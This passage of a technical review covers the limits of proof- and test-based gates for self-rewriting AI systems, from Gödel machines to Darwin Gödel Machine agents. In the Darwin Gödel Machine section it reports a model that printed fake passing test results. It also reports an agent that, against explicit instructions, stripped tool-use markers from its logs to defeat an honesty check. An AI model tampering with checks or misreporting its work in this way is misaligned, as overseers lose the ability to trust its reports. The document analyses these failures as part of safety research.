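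Without this property, a trader could exploit the inductor. Suppose that on infinitely many days the inductor assigned Sₙ only a 70% probability in the cases where its probability on day f(n) would be above 90%. The trader could pay 70 cents each for shares in Sₙ that count only in those cases, then sell them on day f(n) for more than 90 cents. Repeating this would bring unlimited profits, which the inductor's defining condition rules out.

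The inductor has a general kind of trust in its later conclusions, which Löb's theorem rules out for T, but this trust isn't guaranteed on any particular day. The inductor's defining condition rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite number of mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's probabilities on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor. Its probabilities for the first million days could therefore be nonsense, and every theorem about the limit would still hold. So the self-trust theorem gives no assurance to a system that must decide on day 1,000 whether to let its day-2,000 version act unsupervised. Someone might prove a bound for a specific inductor, but the general theorem doesn't provide one.

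The theorem also covers only later beliefs of the same algorithm. If the system rewrites the procedure that sets its probabilities, the theorem doesn't apply to the new procedure.

Suppose the inductor reasons about PA, and PA is consistent. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction of up to g(n) symbols" tends to 1. The inductor doesn't need a proof of the statement first. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA), the claim that PA has no contradiction of any length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

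### Weaker rules for knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid Löb's theorem in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of belief, an agent believes everything the logic proves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. These properties correspond to the derivability conditions D1 to D3. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows. Adding the usual axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction then makes the logic inconsistent.

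Ahrenbach drops the third principle, so his agents may believe something without believing that they believe it. They still never believe contradictions, and whatever they know is true. He adds an axiom that an agent believes S only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows S. A weaker version of this logic requires only that the agent's knowledge not rule out that it knows S. He shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the axioms of either logic.

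The rules for knowledge still lead to a contradiction. Let KS mean "the agent knows S", and let q be a sentence for which the logic proves that q is true if and only if Kq is false.

1. If Kq, then q, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. If q, then not Kq, by the choice of q.
3. So Kq implies its own negation, and the logic proves that Kq is false.
4. The logic therefore proves q, again by the choice of q.
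5. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so Kq. This contradicts line 3.

This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The derivation uses neither Löb's theorem nor the principle that Ahrenbach drops. Ahrenbach could avoid the paradox by banning sentences like q, but he argues that a logic for humanlike agents has to allow them. The derivation doesn't work for belief, because line 1 fails when beliefs can be false.

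A weaker logic of belief might describe some agents well, but it wouldn't help a gate that relies on proofs in T. If T contains enough arithmetic, its provability predicate satisfies D3 whichever logic of belief a designer chooses. Even a predicate that lacked D3 might not help. Grobner mentions Robert Jeroslow's result that a slightly modified consistency sentence remains unprovable when only D1 and D2 hold.

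## Self-rewriting agents gated by proofs or by tests

The gates considered so far test whether a change is safe, but the gate in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) tests whether a change is useful. A Gödel machine acts in an environment, searches for proofs about its own code, and rewrites any part of that code once it proves that the rewrite will bring more reward than continuing without it. Later researchers found such proofs impractical, and since 2025 several groups have built coding agents that rewrite themselves but rely on test scores instead.

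### How a Gödel machine decides

The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor. The other is a proof searcher, which works from six kinds of axiom:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Rewards and costs:** which inputs count as reward, and what each instruction and action costs.
- **Environment:** what the designer knows in advance about how the surroundings respond, such as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
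- **Mathematics:** arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- **Starting state:** what the memory contains at the start, including the machine's own code.
- **Utility:** the quantity to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed part of the memory. They can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine executes the candidate once it has a proof of this statement for some time t:

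The utility of starting the rewrite at time t is greater than the utility of continuing with the current code.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching and may later find a better rewrite. It must therefore prove that executing a rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine executes is "globally optimal" in this sense. The claim is narrower than the term suggests, because the comparison covers only what this particular searcher would find. The machine also never executes a useful rewrite whose usefulness it can't prove.

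One of his examples is an environment that rewards repeatedly pressing a lever. Suppose each press takes one step and earns 1 point, nothing else earns points, and the current code never presses the lever. The machine has 1,000 steps left. Installing a lever-pressing program takes 5 steps, and finding another proof would take at least 10. Switching now earns 995 points, while waiting earns at most 985. The machine can prove this without predicting any later rewrite, because the axioms about rewards limit what any rewrite could earn.

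### Consistent axioms can be false

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but this isn't enough. Its proof assumes that a consistent machine could not prove a rewrite was better than waiting if it wasn't. But a consistent theory can prove false sentences, as PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does. The theorem therefore requires the axioms to be true, or at least to prove only true claims about the utility of rewrites.

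Suppose the lever breaks after 100 presses, although under the axioms every press earns a point. Until a press fails, no observation contradicts the axioms, and the machine finds the same proof as before. The new program only presses the lever. Schmidhuber notes that in such environments the machine may delete its proof searcher because it no longer needs it. If it does, it keeps pressing the broken lever for its last 895 steps.

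Keeping the searcher would cause another problem. The machine can record observations as theorems, so the first failed press would contradict the axiom about presses. The searcher could then prove that any rewrite is useful, including one that erases the problem solver. The consistency of the machine's theory therefore depends partly on the world. Schmidhuber recommends stating predictions as probabilities, because a failure doesn't contradict a prediction with a probability below 1. He recommends the same for the hardware, which can also make errors. But the machine can still prove a harmful rewrite useful if the designer's set of distributions leaves out the true one.

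A Gödel machine can replace the utility function in its axioms only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old function. This requirement prevents it from adopting a bogus function that gives large rewards for nothing, but it also leaves the machine no grounds for correcting the original function if its designer wrote it badly.

### Replacing the proof checker

A Gödel machine may also rewrite its proof searcher, including the part that checks proofs. Asked what stops later rewrites from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that the first rewrite must already be useful in view of all the later ones it leads to. The machine's condition does require this, but whether the machine can prove it depends on the proposed checker. Three proposals that go beyond his discussion illustrate this, with A standing for the machine's axioms.

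The first checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one in half the time. A can often prove this, since it is a claim about what two programs do with strings of symbols. The machine must also prove that the extra speed is worth having. Schmidhuber expects such proofs to be easy, and they may be if the saved time goes to the problem solver. If the saved time instead makes future rewrites happen sooner, the machine must prove that this is good. In general, it can prove in advance only that A will have proved those rewrites useful. To conclude that they *are* useful, it would need a reflection principle for A, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

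The second checker adds some theorems of A as axioms, a change Schmidhuber mentions. Like the later checkers in Milawa, it accepts shorter proofs but doesn't make any new theorems provable.

The third checker uses A together with Con(A). If this larger theory were inconsistent, the checker would accept every rewrite, and A can't prove that the larger theory is consistent. The machine could approve the change only if other axioms limited the damage, as the reward axioms did for the lever.

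A rewrite that removes the checker, as the lever-pressing program does, is the easiest to approve because it doesn't require trusting any future proofs. For a machine of this kind, ending self-improvement may therefore be easier to justify than continuing it.

These limits don't contradict the optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. For other rewrites, humans may be able to do more than the machine, because someone who has good reason to think A is true also has good reason to accept Con(A), and can use it in proofs that the machine can't give. Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about those rewrites, that "humans cannot do much either" if no proof of usefulness exists, doesn't account for these additional proofs.

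### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proofs because no one knows how to prove that a change to their agents will help. Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which determines the model's instructions, tools and working procedure. Whether another tool helps, for example, depends on how the model was trained and on the task. They therefore measure the effect of changes with a coding benchmark, a collection of programming tasks with tests that check the solutions.

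The language model is frozen, meaning that its internal parameters don't change. The agent can rewrite only the surrounding code. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It uses the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts to propose one new feature.
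3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Step 5 does not require the child to be better than its parent. Scores only affect how likely an agent is to become a parent itself. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a stricter gate might have discarded them. The gate can be this loose because the parent stays in the archive, so a bad child wastes only the time spent testing it. A Gödel machine has a single life and can't go back. Schmidhuber points out that if it spent that whole life trying out one way of behaving, it would have no life left in which to use the result.

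The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. This 2025 result used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model. The improvements were ones a programmer might make, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best.

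Part of such a gain can be luck or a close fit to the tasks used in the search. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was real. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as many tasks as the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%, a smaller gain.

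Zhang and colleagues say a key assumption is that an agent with a better coding score is also better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. They also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, and its progress soon slowed, which is some evidence for the assumption.

### An agent that defeated an honesty check

The team also used the system to reduce a form of false reporting. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, its output showed six tests passing when no tests had run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations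 and using real tools.

One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, for example by filtering out reports of tools it hadn't run. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rewrites, although it still made up tool results. It had removed the markers from its logging code, against explicit instructions, so the check could no longer detect the made-up results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because agents that could see it gamed the score more often. The agent changed the evidence that the code relied on, not the code itself. That evidence came from a part of the program the agent could edit. Protecting an evaluator is therefore not enough if the system under evaluation produces the evaluator's input.

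This failure came from using the score as a measure of honesty and has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem. Requiring proofs would not have helped, because a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could correctly prove that removing the markers raises its utility. Recording tool use outside the agent's code would have prevented this particular trick.

### Rewriting the procedure that makes improvements

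*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes several later systems in the same line of work. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its children solve 40 of 120, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its children solve 72 of 120. A has the better score of its own, 50% against 40%. But when each agent's results are combined with its children's, B leads by 53% to 39%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B as a parent. The combined score measures an agent's value for future rewriting more directly than the agent's own score does, but both depend on the same benchmark.

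The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to propose features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. To test whether this produced better improvers, the researchers moved agents developed on paper reviewing and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When they moved only the part that writes improvements, it produced an agent with 62% accuracy within 50 rounds. The original improver usually produced nothing that scored above zero.

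The original grader scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, so some of the transferred skill may be in fixing formats. When the researchers let the improver keep changing as well, a run that started from a transferred agent reached 64% and one that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

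In the main experiments, agents could not change how the system evaluated them or selected parents. The agents also had no access to the final test tasks. Withholding these tasks guards against memorised answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores that guide the search.

An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), shows how a bad benchmark can teach such a system insecure habits. The benchmark included tasks with self-signed certificates, which a secure program normally rejects because no outside authority vouches for them. In response, the part of the hyperagent that writes improvements added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new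 tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The evaluator hadn't been altered and the agents hadn't cheated, but the system had no test that would have exposed the problem.

### Models that judge models

Many kinds of work have no tests that a computer can run. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. For scientific papers or written proofs, researchers often use a language model as the judge, which can be the same model that produces the work.

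A model's judgement of its own work is weak evidence. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite findings that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They conclude that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on external benchmarks.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges improve along with the agents they judge. In each stage of the search, one judge is kept unchanged and grades all the agents, while rival judges compete on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real conference decisions on papers. At the end of the stage, the judge with the best estimated score takes over. The system then deletes the old judge's grades, because grades from different judges aren't comparable.

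If each estimate is within 3 percentage points of the judge's true score on these examples, a new judge can be at most 6 points worse than the old one, since the old judge's estimate may be 3 points too low and the new one's 3 points too high. This limits the damage from a bad replacement, but only as measured by the fixed examples. The system can now replace its judge, but nothing inside the system checks the examples, which was previously true of the judge.

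The method appears to help with coding, where ordinary tests are also available. Running on GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for a search that did not use a model as an additional judge.

The results for paper writing are much harder to interpret. Four automated reviewers accepted the best writer's papers at rates of 5%, 31%, 40% and 86%. The average, 40.5%, was nearly twice the comparison system's, but the reviewers disagreed too much for all of them to be measuring quality well. The most lenient reviewer accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human ones, and it used the same language model that had written the AI papers. Iacob and colleagues treat this as bias towards the model's own work.

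To correct it, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real conference decisions. But equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI-written ones. The method would also penalise a reviewer for accepting an AI-written paper that deserved to be accepted.

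For mathematical proofs, the choice of graders changed the ranking. A panel of three automated graders gave the system's best prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed prover with 4.07. One of the graders came from the same search as the system's prover. Without that grader, the system's prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show which prover is better.

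Tan and colleagues go further by using the model under improvement for every model-driven role in its own improvement loop, so gains can't come from a stronger teacher. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, still keeps the final evaluator isolated from everything the system can edit.

### Which assumptions the system could test

A system that gates changes by tests relies on several external assumptions. It can test each of them in part.

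| Assumption | What the system could test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark measures the intended ability. | Whether gains carry over to other benchmarks and held-out tasks | Faults that all the benchmarks share, and qualities that none of them measures |
| Better scores mean better self-improvement. | Whether high-scoring agents produce better descendants | Changes that do harm only after more generations than the test covers |
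| Nobody has altered the evaluator. | Whether its code still matches a stored copy | Changes to the stored copy, to the comparison program or to the evaluator's input |
| The agents can't affect anything outside their sandbox. | Whether known ways of getting out fail | Ways of getting out that nobody has tried |

The sandbox in the last row is an isolated environment where the agents run. The Darwin Gödel Machine used one with strict time limits, and the hyperagents ran in containers without general network access. An agent could help test its own sandbox by looking for a way out, but the researchers would need a second sandbox around the first and would depend on the agent to report what it found.

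Researchers can fill some of these gaps with better engineering, such as adding security tests to the benchmark and having an outside program record tool use and guard the evaluator's code. But any finite set of tests can miss something, as lean-grey's list of sample calls can. The Gödel machine has a different limit, because a suitable theory A can't prove its own reliability however carefully someone designs the machine. A test-gated system avoids that limit because it doesn't require such a proof, but it runs the risk that the next task will differ from those it has tried.

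Earlier test results can also lose their value when a system rewrites the procedure it uses to improve itself. According to Pu and colleagues, studies of such changes have focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety requirements still hold and people can still intervene. They propose running the old and new procedures side by side with equal budgets. A fair comparison would also need an evaluator that neither procedure can change.

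## Theorems on gates that must judge every update

None of the coding agents in the previous section had a gate that was right about every possible change. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that no gate could be, under different definitions of "right". Most of these theorems are undecidability results, so they don't settle whether any particular self-modifying system can check its own safety.

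### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a program and an update as replacing the current program p with a candidate q. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. Input 0 can stand for a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and output 1 for success. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

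The gate, V, must accept or reject every pair of programs in finitely many steps. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no such gate is both, and have formalised the proof in Lean.

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If V accepts q, q outputs 0. If V rejects q, q outputs 1. Programs can refer to their own code, so such a q exists.
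3. If V accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound.
4. If V rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

The candidate q is good if the gate V rejects it and bad if V accepts it. V always halts, so q does too, and anyone can find q's score by running it. A second gate could judge q correctly by doing so, but it would misjudge a new candidate built likewise from the second gate's code.

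Moser and colleagues say that, for a gate of this kind, this undecidability result is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". Once p is fixed, whether a candidate is an improvement depends only on what it computes, so Rice's theorem already rules out an algorithm that recognises all improvements. They claim three additions: an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, an extension to gates that search, and an account of how time limits restore the guarantee. The first adds little, because a standard textbook proof of Rice's theorem uses the same kind of self-referring program.

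The theorem is also less of a threat to safety than it may seem, because a sound gate rejects q and loses only an improvement. The safety theorem of lean-grey requires only sound policies, and even rejectAll is sound. Moser and colleagues likewise note that either guarantee is trivial to achieve without the other.

### Searching, flipping coins and asking a person

Finding one improvement might be easier for a gate than classifying every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that receives the code of a program that lists proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and it must never return a proposal that isn't one.

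The searcher fails on a list that contains a program q once and p in every other place. When q runs, it applies the searcher to this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q is no improvement. If the searcher returns anything else, or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. If it halts whatever the coins show, a deterministic gate can try every possible sequence of flips and adopt the more probable verdict. The deterministic gate would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

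Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, because a proposer that receives the verdicts on its earlier updates can learn to predict the next verdict.

Moser and colleagues add that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, since such a gate isn't an algorithm. That gives no reason to think the human will judge better. If a program could predict the person's verdicts, a candidate update could run that program and act so that the predicted verdict is wrong.

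### Scores with a time limit

To defeat the gate, q has to run it to the end and then act on the verdict. A time limit prevents this. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and gives a score of 0 to any that hasn't finished. A candidate that runs the gate on itself has to wait while the gate runs the candidate for T steps, so it exceeds the limit.

If the number of proposals and the time it takes to generate each one are also limited, the gate can run every proposal. It then accepts only proposals that improve the score under the time limit, and it finds one whenever one exists.

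The true score can still fall. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates for which the measured score rises every time and the true score drops every time. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
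| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and makes another impossible. None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, so the earlier proof does not explain the decline. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would show the loss. If late answers are useless to the user, the measured score is accurate and the decline does not matter.

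This is a necessity result, like lean-grey's badMod. The claim that every accepted update makes the agent better is false without the assumption that the measured score tracks the true score. In the example, anyone can check this assumption by waiting a little longer, but in general nobody knows how long to wait.

### Candidates that bring a proof

A gate can also require the proposer to prove that q improves on p, much as prove-T requires a proof that a change is conservative. Such a gate is sound if its theory is, but Moser and colleagues point out that it must miss infinitely many improvements. If every improvement had a proof, a program could list them all. No program can do this, because p may score 0 by running forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever.

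With this score, though, the gate misses an improvement only when the current program p runs forever and the theory can't prove that it does. If p halts with output 0, every real improvement q has a simple proof, the record of the run in which q outputs 1. So for this p the gate can accept every improvement, including candidates designed to do the opposite of its verdict. Such a candidate can react to the verdict on one particular proof, but not to the verdicts on all possible proofs, because going through them would never end.

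Safety properties are harder to confirm. No finite run proves, for example, that a program will *never* overwrite a file, so a proof-based gate can fail to approve safe updates whatever the current program is.

### A program that only an outsider can approve

Anyone except the gate can work out the score of q. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn a gap of this kind into a theorem about people and AI systems. They use three definitions:

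- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three properties. One of their constructions uses a system A that examines programs and can report that a program halts on every input. Let G be a program that takes a program P and a text t as input.

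1. G checks whether t is a complete record of A examining P and reporting that P always halts. If it isn't, G stops.
2. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, t) and returns an answer different from P's.

If A is accurate, G always halts. Checking a record takes finitely many steps, and G runs P only if A has reported that P always halts, which is true because A is accurate.

But an accurate A can't report this about G. Suppose t were a record of A doing so. On the input (G, t), G would verify the record and run G on (G, t), which would do the same, and so on forever. A's report would then be false. A also can't report that G sometimes fails to halt, because G always halts. So A never gives an answer about G.

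An inaccurate A could approve G, since a system that approved every program would approve it. Panigrahy and Sharan say this is impossible because G would then have two different outputs for the same input, but a program that runs forever has no output. The theorem still holds because it assumes that A is accurate.

Both A and a human can prove, by an elementary argument, that if A is accurate, then G always halts. A person who trusts A can therefore conclude that G always halts. If A reached the same conclusion and reported it, the report would make itself false. The person can safely draw the conclusion because G looks only for records of A, not of the person.

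The human therefore needs no special insight, only the ability to act on an assumption that A can't act on. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could approve G too, though it would have its own version of G. As Panigrahy and Sharan observe, retraining A to handle G produces a new system with the same problem. People who mistakenly trusted the careless system would use the same argument to "prove" that its version of G always halts, but it runs forever on some inputs. Under the theorem's definition, a solution is provably correct if its correctness follows from what people assume about A.

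Of these results, this one comes closest to showing unverifiability, and it does show it if A reports every program that some theory T proves always halts. T can prove the sentence beginning "if A is accurate". If T also proved that A is accurate, it would prove that G always halts, so A would report G and be wrong. So if A is accurate, T can't prove that it is.

The gap remains when runs have a time limit. For a limit of, say, a billion steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program D that runs A on the question of whether D halts within the limit. If A answers no, D halts at once. Otherwise D loops forever. An accurate A can't answer no while D still has time to halt, because D would then halt within the limit. A therefore has to work for almost a billion steps or answer "don't know". A person who trusts A can show in a few lines that D doesn't halt within the limit. D halts only after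 A has said that D won't halt in time, so if A is right, D doesn't halt in time. Moser and colleagues could use a time limit to get around self-reference because their gate had more time than the candidate, but here A's running time is part of D's.

A similar program does something harmful if A classifies it as harmless, and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, always halts and does no harm while running, it can never classify this program as harmless, even though the program is harmless. A gate based on A would have to reject the program, so the system would miss a harmless update but wouldn't become unsafe as a result.

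### Many safe updates and few unsafe ones

A gate that is allowed to make occasional mistakes needs a different standard. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes two conditions for a system that receives updates forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth update if the update is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the update if the update is safe.

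- All the δₙ together must add up to a finite number. The system then has a chance of never accepting an unsafe update.
- All the TPRₙ together must add up to infinity, so that the system doesn't stop accepting safe updates.

A gate that rejects everything meets only the condition on δₙ, and one that accepts everything meets only the condition on TPRₙ.

Scrivens argues that classifiers can't meet both. A classifier measures some features of an update and uses them to predict whether the update is safe. Scrivens assumes that any features found among safe updates also turn up among unsafe ones.

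In the simplest case, no combination of features is more than 20 times as common among safe updates as among unsafe ones. Any classifier then accepts safe updates at most 20 times as often as unsafe ones, so if the δₙ add up to 1, the TPRₙ add up to at most 20. For cases with no such fixed ratio, Scrivens proves that TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The TPRₙ again have a finite sum if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1 and the safe and unsafe updates overlap enough for that p.

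The trade-off can be severe. In a standard example, the features of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the best possible classifier is set to accept one unsafe update in a million, it accepts fewer than one safe update in ten thousand. Over a million updates, its TPRₙ values add up to about 87, compared with 500,000 for a gate that accepts half of all safe updates. But Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier can sometimes meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n).

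Two neural networks used as gates failed in different ways in tests on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. One, trained once to recognise safe updates, kept accepting 37% of the unsafe ones. The other, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every update after step 42.

Scrivens's alternative, a verifier, starts from a version already known to be safe. The margin m is the distance between some measured quantity and the value at which it becomes dangerous, such as the distance between a robot and the nearest obstacle. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes this quantity by at most L · d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. An update that moves the parameters by less than m/L therefore can't bring the quantity to its dangerous value. The verifier accepts all such updates and rejects the rest. If m and L are correct, δₙ is exactly 0, while TPRₙ can stay well above 0.

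Scrivens concludes that safety gates "should be built on verification, not classification". But the verifier's rule also classifies updates, by their distance from the safe version. If m and L are correct, no update within distance m/L is unsafe, so the overlap assumption is false for this feature. The verifier does better because somebody has given it m and L, and a classifier with the same information would do just as well.

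The condition on TPRₙ also counts accepted updates whether or not they improve the system. A verifier that accepts tiny, harmless changes around one fixed version meets this condition, even though the system never gets much better.

### Where the constant comes from

Scrivens tests the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The experiment adds 147,456 new parameters and trains them on Wikipedia text. "Safe" here means only that the model still predicts text reasonably well. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, must stay below 32.6. After training it is 16.3, which leaves a margin of 16.3.

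Scrivens estimated L at 0.168 by changing the parameters in 100 random directions, measuring how much the perplexity changed, and including a safety factor of 5. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. All 50 random updates tested inside this ball were safe, and the gate's TPR was 0.352.

Fifty safe samples don't establish that δ is 0. If 5% of the updates in the ball were unsafe, 50 random samples would still all be safe about 8% of the time. The claim that δ is 0 therefore depends on L, and sampling random directions is a poor way to find L, because L has to cover the steepest direction.

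If perplexity is close to a linear function of the 147,456 parameters near the starting point, the steepest of 100 random directions would typically have roughly 1/140 of the greatest slope. Even with the safety factor, the estimate of L would then be about 28 times too low. The cap on the radius happens to allow for an estimate up to 38 times too low, so the ball may well be safe, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Random test updates are also unlikely to find the steep directions that an optimiser could follow.

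In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens states that for language models a δ of 0 is conditional on the estimate of L. Two of the paper's experiments suggest caution. In one, where a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles, the gate estimated a new L each time the system moved to a new ball, and in one of five runs it accepted 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks.

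The other experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Whenever training moved the model outside its current ball, the system tested it on 50 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The final model failed this test. If the run kept only accepted updates, the system wrongly accepted at least one.

For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates a bound on L from the equations that govern the system, so no estimate is needed. The guarantee still covers only a fixed list of situations. Scrivens also proves that a suitable bound exists for a common type of language model, but leaves open how to calculate a practical one.

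The theorem about the verifier thus gives a sufficient condition for safety. If m and L are right, the gate never accepts an unsafe update. L is an external assumption in the GPT-2 test, but Scrivens's argument does not rule out a system establishing it, and a program can already do so for small controllers.

### From all systems to this system

Gumbau Mezquita argues for a much stronger conclusion in the unreviewed preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026): only a narrow system, one that has stopped changing what it computes, can have a lasting safety certificate.

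The preprint describes self-modification as an operation Φ that turns each program into its successor. What the successor computes may depend only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written. Safety can be any property of what a program computes. The main theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

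Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after one step. Gumbau Mezquita explains that the proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under Φ. This undecidability result is correct.

A corollary then makes two further claims:

- No algorithm can take a program known to be safe and determine whether its successor is safe.
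- An algorithm can certify that a system stays safe only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

Neither claim follows from the theorem, and both are false. The preprint's own example refutes the claim about a single step. In that example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ produces a successor that gives the old answer on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right.

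A different Φ refutes the claim about lasting certificates. "Safe" again means halting on every input. A program's successor first runs that program on input 0. If the result is an even number n, the successor outputs n + 2, whatever its own input. Otherwise it runs forever. This Φ meets the theorem's conditions, since a program that always outputs 1 is safe but has an unsafe successor.

If the system starts with the program that always outputs 0, the next version always outputs 2, the one after that 4, and so on. The system never stops changing what it computes, and a short induction proves that every version is safe.

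Systems much more capable than a counter can also have lasting certificates. Suppose a system's outputs are commands, and command 13 deletes a file. The system consists of an arbitrary program inside a wrapper that replaces every 13 with 0, and the program can rewrite itself in any way that leaves the wrapper in place. No version of the system ever issues command 13, and the proof doesn't depend on the program inside. The system can still compute anything that doesn't require it to output 13.

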